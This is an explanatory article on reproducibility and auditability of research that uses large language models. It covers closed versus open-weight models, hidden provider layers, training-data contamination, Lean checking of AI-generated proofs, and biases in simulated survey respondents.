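# Reproducing and auditing research that relies on large language models

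## What it means to reproduce or audit a study that uses a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates text by picking one token after another. Researchers in many fields now use LLMs to label documents, extract data from archives, stand in for survey respondents, run experiments and look for proofs. The survey chapter *AI and Research Methods* (2026) covers six uses in political science alone, from annotating text to simulating populations of interacting agents.

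Researchers usually make computational work checkable by publishing the data and code so that others can run them. This assumes that the researchers know what their instrument is and can share it, but with an LLM, often neither is true. The company that runs the model controls much of what shapes the output, and published papers omit much of what the researchers chose themselves, above all the wording of the prompt.

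Consider a study of incivility in politics. A researcher has 10,000 posts by elected politicians, gets an LLM to label each post civil or uncivil, and regresses the label on the author's party:

uncivil = α + β · party + error

Both variables are either 0 or 1, so β is the difference between the two parties in the share of posts labelled uncivil. Readers will remember this number. It is a downstream estimate, meaning a statistical result computed from data an LLM produced.

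Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran nearly this design on legislators' tweets, with chamber and gender as controls. They compared ten combinations of model and prompting style. Republicans appeared more uncivil than Democrats under all ten sets of LLM labels, and the difference was significant in eight. The gold labels, assigned by human coders and used as the reference, gave a coefficient with the opposite sign. A reader could not have detected this discrepancy from a regression table based on any one of the ten sets.

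### From the prompt to the stored label

A single post goes through more steps than a methods section usually describes. The researcher's script first puts the post into a prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a standard form for it: a description of the task, a definition of each category with signs that a post does or doesn't belong to it, an optional rule for borderline cases, and an instruction to answer only with a small structured record containing the label and a confidence rating. The script then sends the prompt, the model's name and some settings to an API, the interface through which a program reaches a hosted model. The best known setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model draws the next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one.

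The next steps depend on who runs the model. Researchers can reach a closed model only through a provider's website or API. The provider may place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the researcher's text. Researchers can write system prompts too, so they have to specify in a paper whose prompt they mean. An input filter may screen the request. The model then computes probabilities, the decoding step uses them to pick tokens, and an output filter may block or alter the answer. These filters, and the refusals that developers train into the model itself, are called guardrails. On the researcher's machine, a parser, usually a few lines of code, turns the answer into a 0 or a 1 and stores it.

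With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the architecture, determine what the model computes), the tokenizer and the code to run it. Most parts of the system that would otherwise be hidden are then absent or readable.

| Layer | Effect on the post | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the researcher's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
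| Researcher's prompt | Wraps the post in instructions and definitions | Visible | Visible |
| Provider's system prompt | Adds instructions before the researcher's text | Hidden | None; any default text is in the downloaded files |
| Input filter | Refuses or alters the request | Hidden, except for an error or refusal | None, unless the researcher installs one |
| Model | Turns text into probabilities for the next token | Name and version at most | Weights visible, training data often secret |
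| Decoding | Picks tokens from the probabilities | Only the settings that the API exposes | Visible |
| Output filter | Blocks or alters the answer | Hidden, except for an error or refusal | None, unless the researcher installs one |
| Parser | Turns the answer into 0 or 1 | Visible | Visible |

The right-hand column applies only if the model runs on the researcher's machine. Many people rent open-weight models through an API instead, and some use a routing service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, show that under such a service, the standard advice to use open weights and set the temperature to zero is not enough to make text classifications reproducible. Even with a local copy, the training data is usually unknown. A fully open model comes with its training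 data and training code, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find only one notable family of such models, AI2's OLMo.

Hidden layers matter for β when they treat the parties differently, and the visible parser can make this worse. Suppose each party wrote 5,000 posts, of which 500 (10%) are uncivil, so the true difference is zero. An output filter blocks the answers for 150 of party A's uncivil posts and 50 of party B's, perhaps because party A's politicians use more of the words that trigger it. If the parser records every blocked answer as "civil", the measured shares are 7% and 9%, and the paper reports a gap of two percentage points. Dropping the blocked posts barely helps, because the shares become 7.2% and 9.1%. The researcher could have caught this by counting blocked answers by party, but a reader could catch it only if the paper gives the whole configuration (all the choices behind an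 output, including the model, version, prompt, settings and processing of the answer).

### Reproduction, replication, robustness, auditability

Reproducing a study means running the same code and model on the same data to see whether the reported result returns. For the incivility study, this means sending the same 10,000 posts to the same version of the model with the same script, then comparing β with the reported value. Replicating a study means repeating it with new data, such as posts from a later year. A finding is robust if it holds with other reasonable models, prompts or settings on the same data.

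A study's results can be far from robust even when every run is done correctly. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models use the same rubric to score how exposed the same work tasks are to AI. Agreement between models fell as low as 57%. The paper's county-level estimates ranged from significantly negative to positive and insignificant, depending on which model did the scoring.

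Some disciplines swap the first two terms. The definitions above agree with those in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. The report defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, following Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), instead use "replicability" for the rerun with the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for the same model on new data.

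Researchers used "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently before LLMs existed. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. In political science, Gary King's influential 1995 article on the subject uses "replication" for everything. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper reversed Claerbout's usage with little justification, and in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery adopted the reversed meanings for the badges it puts on articles. Barba sees no remedy except for authors to define their terms every time. In an LLM study, a claim such as "our results replicate" is therefore uninformative until the reader knows what the authors held constant.

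Standards also differ on how close the second result must come to the first. In many cases, the National Academies expect a reproduction to match the original almost bit for bit. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider this the wrong standard for models that generate text probabilistically. They would accept a rerun if its results fell within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the reported mean performance. Similar margins would apply to disagreement on individual items and to the downstream coefficients.

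Much of this dispute goes away if the incivility study is treated as two steps, labelling and regression. The labelling step uses the LLM to produce a stored file of 10,000 zeros and ones, and a rerun can be expected to match the original only within a margin. The regression takes that file as input and should return the same β on any computer, to the last reported digit. Authors who archive the labels and rerun only the regression have reproduced only the step that doesn't use an LLM.

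A study is auditable if an outsider can establish what the researchers did and check it, even when nobody can rerun it. This is close to the first of the National Academies' general questions about any scientific result, which is whether the data and analysis are clear and transparent enough for someone to check it. King's standard was stricter: a third party should need no further information from the author. Suppose the provider has withdrawn the model behind the incivility study, but the archive contains the posts, the exact prompt, every raw answer and the parser. An auditor can't reproduce the study but can still count the refusals, read the odd cases and hand-code a random sample. A study can also be reproducible but not auditable, because a closed model may return the same labels month after month while no outsider can tell which instructions or filters helped to produce them.

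### What the existing norms require

Three sets of norms predate LLMs. The most general are the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) applies them to algorithms, tools and workflows as well as data, and does not prescribe a technical implementation.

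In political science, Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) began in 2010 as a committee of the American Political Science Association, according to FORRT's *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)*. It led to a joint statement by journal editors, *Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT)* (2015). More than two dozen journals committed in the statement to requiring authors, from January 2016, to deposit the data they cite in a trusted repository and describe the analytic procedures their claims rest on.

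Economics relies on the replication package, a deposit of code and data that comes with the article and centers on a README file. The Social Science Data Editors' *template README* asks authors to state where each dataset came from and how others can get it, what software and computing power the analysis needs, and which steps lead to the published results, with as little manual intervention as possible. ZBW's *The README File* (2026), a guide from the German national library for economics, calls this template the de facto standard in the field.

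Under these norms, researchers should identify their inputs, give others access to them, document each transformation, preserve the material and protect the people in it. Using an LLM complicates each of these tasks.

Identification is supposed to rely on version numbers and persistent identifiers. The file of posts can have both, but the model's name may not refer to a fixed version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names ending in "latest". A fixed version name is better, but it doesn't cover the system prompt and filters around the model. It can also be unclear which data count as input. Vilhuber, in *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, distinguishes the data used to train the model, the data under analysis and the model's output. The researcher can describe the last two. For most models, nobody outside the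 developer can describe the training data, so researchers can't rule out that it included the posts under study.

Norms on access have never required everything to be public. DA-RT lets editors exempt restricted data, and the template README accepts a description of how to apply for them. A commercial API seems to exceed this standard, since anyone with a credit card can use it, but they can use only the service as it runs that day. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Could AI be (in) FAIR?* quotes FAIR criteria for AI models under which a model is accessible when it "may be readily downloaded", which closed models fail. The Center criticizes such criteria for treating the model as a static object and not addressing research that merely uses one.

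Documenting how a post becomes a label is even harder. Human coders apply a rule written in a codebook. A language model also receives written instructions in its prompt, but the rule that actually separates civil from uncivil posts is spread over billions of weights. Publishing the weights lets others run that rule but not read it. Researchers also do not usually report every prompt they tried before settling on the final one, which, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note, leaves room for honest error and selective reporting.

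*Philosophy of Open Science* (Leonelli, 2023) argues that researchers should not record every detail of a procedure, but should judge which components most affect the outcome and make those accessible. This is good advice for the researcher's side of the API, where documenting the prompt and the parser matters more than documenting folder names. It gives little guidance on the provider's side, because nobody can judge the importance of a filter without knowing that it exists.

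Researchers can't preserve a closed model because they have no copy to deposit. They can archive open weights, although the size of the weights is a problem for most repositories. The FAIR principles listed on the University of Exeter's *Fair data* page include the rule that a dataset's description should stay accessible when the dataset itself is gone. If this rule is applied to a withdrawn model, the description can only be as good as what the provider disclosed while the model was running.

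Finally, the norms for protecting participants focus on the risk at publication, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept rich metadata in place of sensitive data. In an LLM study, the data leave the researcher's hands much earlier, with the first API call. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, written for economic historians, therefore puts the question of whether the data may go to an LLM at all near the start of the workflow. The question is easy for public posts by politicians but harder for interview transcripts or patient records. With those, protecting people can conflict with keeping an audit trail, because a model's raw answers tend to repeat passages of the text it labels.

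### Vilhuber's case for continuity

In a December 2024 talk, *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Lars Vilhuber (2024) concluded that LLMs "are not special" where reproducibility is concerned, though they magnify the difficulties of an average economics paper. As data editor of the American Economic Association, he is responsible for checking its journals' replication packages, more than 1,700 of them by the time of the talk. Almost none of those had used an LLM.

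He explains in his chapter that paying a company to run a language model extends what economists already do. They have long used commercial software that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also use confidential data that researchers may see only while physically in the United States, often in a secure room, and they download statistics through APIs whose "latest" figures the issuing agency may later revise. Meanwhile, most authors neglect basics such as a main script that runs the whole analysis, which only 31% of 8,280 packages from about 20 leading economics journals included.

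In the talk, Vilhuber also tried to rerun an LLM package from 2023. The package did not list the software versions it needed, and its script prompted him for an access key instead of using the stored one. The script then failed because OpenAI had changed its programming interface. After he installed the older library, it failed again with a message that the model did not exist or that he had no access to it. The actual cause was that the account had no credit. When the script finally ran, it returned a list of twenty ways AI might increase inequality, which differed from the original list.

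Every obstacle except the last is an ordinary software problem with a known fix, which supports Vilhuber's view. The differing list is harder to explain. The script specified a dated version of the model, but we cannot tell from a single rerun whether randomness in decoding or a change by the provider caused the difference.

Much of Vilhuber's argument is right. The labels in the incivility study fit in a small file that any repository will accept, and he observes that economists who use APIs mostly use them to acquire or encode data, which produces similar outputs. Journals have also learned from handling restricted data to accept evidence that an analysis was run instead of requiring a rerun. *AEA Replication Package Preparation*, by the AEA Data Editor, describes a pilot scheme in which a package with a certified record of its execution does not need to be run again.

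Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that critics of LLMs often apply a standard that established methods rarely meet. They point out that two trained coders using the same codebook have always produced somewhat different labels, and that nobody can recruit the same crowd of online workers twice.

The analogy with software and restricted data fails for closed models, however, because they offer no comparable fixed object. An old version of a statistics package still works where it is installed, and because it computes a published formula, a second program can check its results. A confidential dataset stays in its secure room, where the next researcher with clearance can open the same file. Vilhuber acknowledges that providers updated many earlier LLMs "on-the-fly", so that software and data inputs changed in an uncontrolled fashion, and he names downloadable models as one possible solution, with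 some loss of quality. His argument therefore holds almost fully for an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine, but for a closed model it holds only for the steps up to the API.

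## Choosing a model that the claim can rest on

How much a researcher loses by using a closed model depends on what the study claims. A record of the conversation is enough to show that a chatbot once recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, but others can check a claim that it does so in 5% of cases only if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sort research claims along these lines and ask which a closed model can support. They focus on studies whose conclusions about a model should hold, to some degree, for its future behavior. They consider closed models unsuitable for most of these studies and give three reasons.

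### Versioning, credit assignment and information restriction

A model's name doesn't guarantee a stable system, because the provider may update or withdraw the model. Even if the weights stay the same, the output can change with the provider's hardware, software or numerical precision, which providers rarely disclose. A provider could largely solve the problem by letting users pick an exact version, keeping old versions available and giving credible assurances about both, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does. Reporting the version and date at least helps readers see when they should not expect the same behavior. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is fixed, but the public copy may disappear, so researchers should note where and when they got it and keep their own if the license allows.

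The credit assignment problem arises because a closed model is usually more than a language model. The service may add a system prompt, filters, web search, a memory of past conversations or hidden reasoning steps. Language models do better at arithmetic when they can call a calculator, so a researcher who compares two commercial chatbots on arithmetic may be comparing their calculators rather than their language models. Nobody outside the company can separate the parts. Even if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate the whole product but couldn't say why one product did better than another.

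The information restriction problem is that a closed model typically returns only text, while many tests need the model's probabilities. The most reliable way to find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar is to compare the probability it gives to a correct sentence with the probability it gives to a nearly identical incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct also measures its skill at answering questions, which favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some APIs return probabilities for the tokens the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that returns them for tokens the researcher chooses.

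With the standard prompt that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose, the model writes a confidence rating along with each label. That rating is generated text and may not match the probability the model assigned to the label. With an open-weight model, the researcher in the incivility study can read the probabilities of "civil" and "uncivil" directly and use them to find borderline posts.

The table below gives Michaelov and colleagues' conclusions for six kinds of claim.

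| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: a system did this at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable solution: the output can be checked by other means | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: how a model behaves on given inputs | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning | Yes |
| Comparison: how two or more models differ | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
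| Behavioral interpretability: explaining a model through its outputs | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model through its internal states | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or training code |

"Only in principle" amounts to "no" for now, because the conditions depend on providers. The evaluation row is also slightly too favorable. Solving versioning would be enough to evaluate a product as a whole, but a claim about the language model inside it would also require solving credit assignment.

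### Where the incivility study belongs

The incivility study isn't in this table because its main claim is about politicians. The first question in Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for authors is whether any main result depends on a model's behavior generalizing. The answer can be "no" if a paper uses the model only to generate candidate solutions and evaluates them by other means. For the incivility study, whether the answer can be "no" depends on how the researchers check the labels.

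Suppose researchers label all 10,000 posts in one run, store the labels, then draw 500 posts at random and have trained people code them. Comparing the two sets of labels for those 500 posts gives an estimate of the error rate in the stored file. If the provider later changes the model, the file and its error rate stay the same. A closed model is enough here because the labels are candidate solutions that people have checked by sampling.

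Now suppose the authors test the model on 500 posts in March, find it 92% accurate, and label the other 9,500 in June. They are assuming that the model did not change between March and June. This makes the study partly an evaluation, so the versioning problem applies in full. It applies even more to authors who hand-code no posts and cite the accuracy that another team measured a year earlier.

Sampling is a weaker check than it may look. In the earlier example, a filter caused 150 uncivil posts from party A and 50 from party B to be mislabeled as "civil". A random sample of 500 would contain about ten of these 200 posts, too few to show reliably that the filter treated the parties differently, so the authors still need to count refusals by party. The check still matters, since Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's gold labels reversed the sign of the coefficient.

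### What each degree of openness adds

A model can be closed, partly open or fully open, depending on which parts its developer publishes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three parts: the weights, the training data and the pipeline (the code and documentation for building the model). OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 have open weights only. Fully open models include AI2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 and Lucie-7B, while Timoneda and Vallejo Vera list only one family.

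Open weights ease the three problems above and give the researcher a copy that the provider can't revoke. The researcher can also keep the text under study on their own machine. Hussain, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science*, stress this last advantage because behavioral scientists often work with health data or with vulnerable groups such as children.

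When developers also publish the training data and code, researchers can study where a behavior came from. They can also search the data for the posts they plan to label, since a model can look better than it is if its training data included the test material. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that researchers can see when a behavior appeared. These materials are optional but useful for a study that only needs labels, and nearly indispensable for one that attributes a bias to the training data.

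Even a fully open model requires some trust in its developer. With open-source software, a user can often rebuild the program from the published code and confirm that it matches the one they run. Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for LLMs because training the same model twice on the same data gives different weights, and very few organizations could afford the training anyway. Users can confirm that they have the files the developer published, but not that the published data produced them. There are methods for proving this, but so far they work only for small models. The published data may also include text written by a closed model, or may be only a list of web addresses whose contents have since changed.

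### The dispute over closed models

Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University, made an early case against closed models in 2023. As ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarizes it, he objected that companies do not let outsiders inspect their models, do not reveal what they trained them on and may change them at any time. He proposed that academics build open models together, and gave the example of BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers had developed with the company Hugging Face. He conceded that such projects had less money than companies and that models became obsolete within weeks or months. He also thought that the models companies such as Meta chose to give away were an unstable basis for science.

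Later critics mostly accept that companies will build the models, and place demands on the people who use them. Palmer, Smith and Spirling argued in 2024 that using a proprietary model in academic research requires explicit justification. In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to prioritize open models and standardize what they report. Michaelov and colleagues go furthest, wanting reviewers to treat inferences from closed models without adequate mitigation as valid grounds for rejection.

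Closed models may do the job better, and Vilhuber expects some loss of quality from models that researchers can download. Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody can compare closed models reliably, so reported performance alone is generally no reason to prefer one. This is right about leaderboards and published benchmark scores, but too strict for a team choosing how to label 10,000 posts. The team can run two models on the same few hundred hand-coded posts and see which makes fewer mistakes. The ranking only has to hold for the labels the team is about to store, even if it changes next year. An open-weight model with twice the error rate may lead the study to a wrong result, even if others can reproduce that result exactly.

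Another objection to open-weight models is their cost. They need hardware and some expertise, and the weights alone of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Michaelov and colleagues reply that software packages have made these models easier to run, that publicly funded services in the United States and Europe give researchers free access to the internal states of popular ones, and that companies host them cheaply. They say this hosting resolves the versioning problem. Higton, Tucker and Barrie's results on routing services, described earlier, show that this is too optimistic when the service can send each request to a different host. A team that rents an open-weight model should therefore fix the host as well as the model.

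Some studies need a closed model because that model is what they study. A researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect voters should use the chatbots that voters use. Michaelov and colleagues accept this reason and compare such studies with earlier work on gender bias in Google Translate, where the product mattered because people relied on it. They ask researchers to justify the choice explicitly and to limit their claims to what the system did at the time of the study.

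Openness can also harm people other than the researcher. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training, and that knowledge of the weights, data or pipeline can help attackers. When someone finds a flaw, the developer has no simple, robust way to patch it. Publishing training data exposes developers to lawsuits over copyright and personal information, so they may leave out good data and end up with a weaker model. They conclude that no degree of openness is always best. Their argument applies mainly to what developers should release and what organizations should deploy. A political scientist who labels public posts on a university computer adds little to these risks by downloading weights that are already public, although it is sensible to check that the file matches the developer's original.

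### Output that can be checked without trusting the model

The case for using a closed model is strongest when others can verify the result without knowing anything about how the model produced it. Mathematics is the clearest example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to an internal model that the company is still working to release. Outsiders could not prompt this model, so it was even less accessible than an ordinary closed model.

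Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in full logical detail. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Writing such proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI can now translate proofs into formal ones, and in 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

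The value of the checking became clear within a day of release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

About 45% of the papers did include Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post sets out what a reader has to establish before relying on such code, most importantly that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The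 statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's kernel would reject any proof of this false statement, but it can't detect when a true and proved statement is weaker than the one in the paper.

Something like this happened in the OpenAI release. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though the company had never claimed that all of the code did. Paper 194, for instance, offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. A person who knows Lean can usually spot such a gap quickly, but this is harder when the statement depends on definitions that nobody has reviewed. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions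 in an AI-generated library.

The reader also has to run the code. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's blogger ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. The kernel may also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents found several in 2026. The remedy from de Moura, who created Lean, is a single command that rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. They didn't need the prompt, the model's version or its training data to check the proof.

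Once a proof passes these tests, the theorem is true as stated, even if the model is secret. But the proof shows almost nothing about how the model found it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the results came with their prompts, and the same ten came with a summary of the model's reasoning. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but outsiders can't check this. They also can't tell whether a key idea was already in the training data.

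The success rate is a claim about the model, so it needs different evidence than the theorems do. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Going by OpenAI's account, Leech and colleagues say 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which makes the rate of full solutions about 6%. Publishing the number of attempts was useful, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the 372 successes came from 400 problems or 40,000. But to test the 6%, an outsider would need the full list of problems, the prompts and the model. Under the categories in Michaelov and colleagues' table, each proof is a verifiable solution and the success rate is an evaluation.

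A week before the release, mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which the Institute for Advanced Study hosts, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. But OpenAI gave an average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It appeals to the norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. Lean can verify the argument, but a person still has to understand it and take responsibility for it.

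Few outputs in the social sciences are as easy to check as a proof. If an LLM extracts a figure from an archive and quotes the sentence it came from, a text search can confirm that the sentence exists, but it won't find figures the model missed. No program can confirm that a label of "uncivil" is correct, and checking all 10,000 labels by hand would mean doing the work the LLM was supposed to replace. In the incivility study, the exception for verifiable output therefore applies only to the labels that can be checked against the hand-coded sample.

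### From the claim to a written justification

A researcher can turn all this into a procedure with four steps.

1. Write down each claim in a sentence, keeping claims about the world apart from claims about the model. Papers often slip from one to the other, for example by concluding that parties differ in civility and then adding that LLMs are good at detecting it.
2. Work out what access each claim needs. The table below does this for claims that an incivility paper might make.
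3. Choose the model. If the texts may not leave the researcher's machine, closed models are out, whatever the claim. Otherwise, test at least one open-weight model and any closed candidate on the same hand-coded posts, and take the open-weight model unless its errors would matter for the result. If a closed model wins, label the posts with the open-weight model too and report whether β changes.
4. Write the justification into the methods section: why this model, which threats apply, what the authors did about them and which conclusions they therefore don't draw.

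| Claim | What it needs | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's posts in this archive were less civil than party B's | Stored labels and a random hand-coded sample from the same run | Closed or open-weight |
| This model detects incivility with 92% accuracy | A fixed copy that others can run | Open-weight |
| Model X detects incivility better than model Y | Fixed copies of both, without hidden layers | Open-weight |
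| The model is harsher on party A because of its training data | Weights, training data and training code | Fully open |
| A popular chatbot called party A's posts less civil when users asked | The product itself, with dated records of its answers | Closed |

A short justification for the incivility study, with invented numbers, could read: "We used a closed model because it mislabelled 6% of 500 randomly chosen, hand-coded posts, against 11% for the best open-weight model we could run. All labels come from one run on 3 and 4 March. We cannot see the provider's system prompt or filters, so we report refusals by party. Using labels from the open-weight model instead gives a coefficient of the same sign and similar size. We make no claim about how either model would label other posts."

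## Undisclosed training data and fine-tuning

Researchers who have justified their choice of model and kept a copy of its weights usually still don't know what text it was trained on. Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples such as good answers to typical requests. They often add preference training, which rewards answers that human raters like. Either stage can expose the model to the answers researchers are looking for in a study, and post-training also changes how the model answers.

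### When the model has already seen the answers

Suppose the incivility study tests its model on 500 posts that another team coded and put online, and the model's training data included 200 of these posts with their labels. If the model gets 99% of those 200 right and 85% of the other 300, its measured accuracy is 90.6%. On the 9,500 posts it labels next, which have no published labels, its accuracy is 85%. The measured accuracy implies about 890 errors in those posts, but the model makes about 1,425.

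Test data can leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) tested the effect by deliberately leaking test data to a model that had to predict which films a user would choose. The leak raised the model's score by 29.3% on the user-film pairs in the leaked data, but by only 2.6% on the rest. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes a similar experiment on finding security flaws in code, where scores rose almost linearly with the share of the test set that leaked. It also reports data leakage in 57% of the papers on LLMs and security that it considered.

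Deliberate leaks probably exaggerate the effect. In the security experiment, the model was trained on the leaked items ten times during fine-tuning, whereas a web page may appear once in pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which reports several experiments within a single training run, found that the effect of minor contamination had almost completely disappeared by the end of pretraining. An item's presence in the training data therefore doesn't show how much it helped the model.

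Researchers can also leak test items into a model's training data by pasting them into a service whose provider trains on user data. Balloccu and colleagues warned about this in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* in 2024, when many researchers were testing ChatGPT through its website. Michaelov and colleagues count such leaks among the overlaps between training and test data that can confound a study even if the model's weights are open.

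A simulated survey has the same problem if the model has read the real survey's results. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, the survey company that published the study, has an interest in this result. Memorized polls would explain the difference in accuracy, but so would the large amount of text about Trump, from which a model could infer opinions without having seen a poll.

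Memorization can't explain every success. A *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-4 was less accurate in predicting the sizes of the effects, which it put at about twice their real size, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

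Models can also recognize an experiment from its instructions. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), several models named the authors and title of the paper behind an asset-market experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies that simulate groups of people, found that six leading models correctly identified the underlying experiment in 65.2% of cases. Some of these models may have inferred the experiment's purpose from a heavy-handed prompt rather than recalled it from training data. The difference hardly matters for the study's validity, because a simulated participant may act out the hypothesis in either case.

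Forecasting has a version of this problem called look-ahead bias, in which the model uses information from after the forecast date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". If a model predicts that the share price will rise further, its training data probably also included the next day's news.

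In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured the effect with 254 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. Fifteen models gave a probability for each event. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

| Questions | Average forecast of ten cloud models | Average forecast of five small local models | Gap |
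|---|---|---|---|
| 208 questions, some resolved before the models' cutoffs | 0.254 | 0.345 | 35.8% |
| 94 questions resolved after every model's cutoff | 0.312 | 0.340 | 8.9% |

Most of the large models' lead disappears on the new questions. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, better than either group. Douven attributes the change to contamination, but the large models also lost a legitimate advantage. Most of them had more recent training data, which covered more of the run-up to the older events even where it didn't include the outcome.

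### How post-training changes a simulated respondent

People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to reward courtesy and helpfulness. A model fine-tuned on those ratings will agree too often if it stays courteous and helpful when it plays a survey respondent. Survey researchers test for this by also asking the opposite question. If 55% of simulated respondents agree that the town should build a bypass, and 65% of the same respondents agree that it shouldn't, at least 20% agreed with both.

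Simulated people seem to be too positive. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a study of reactions to Serbian social media posts, the positive bias reached 13 percentage points and appeared across models and prompts. The study does not settle the cause. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated respondents gave answers that were too coherent and too narrow in range. Pew Research Center says that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

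When simulated respondents disagree too little, effects look larger. Suppose a message moves the average answer by 0.3 on a five-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, as they might among real people, the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the effect is half a standard deviation, and the study will appear to need far fewer participants than it does.

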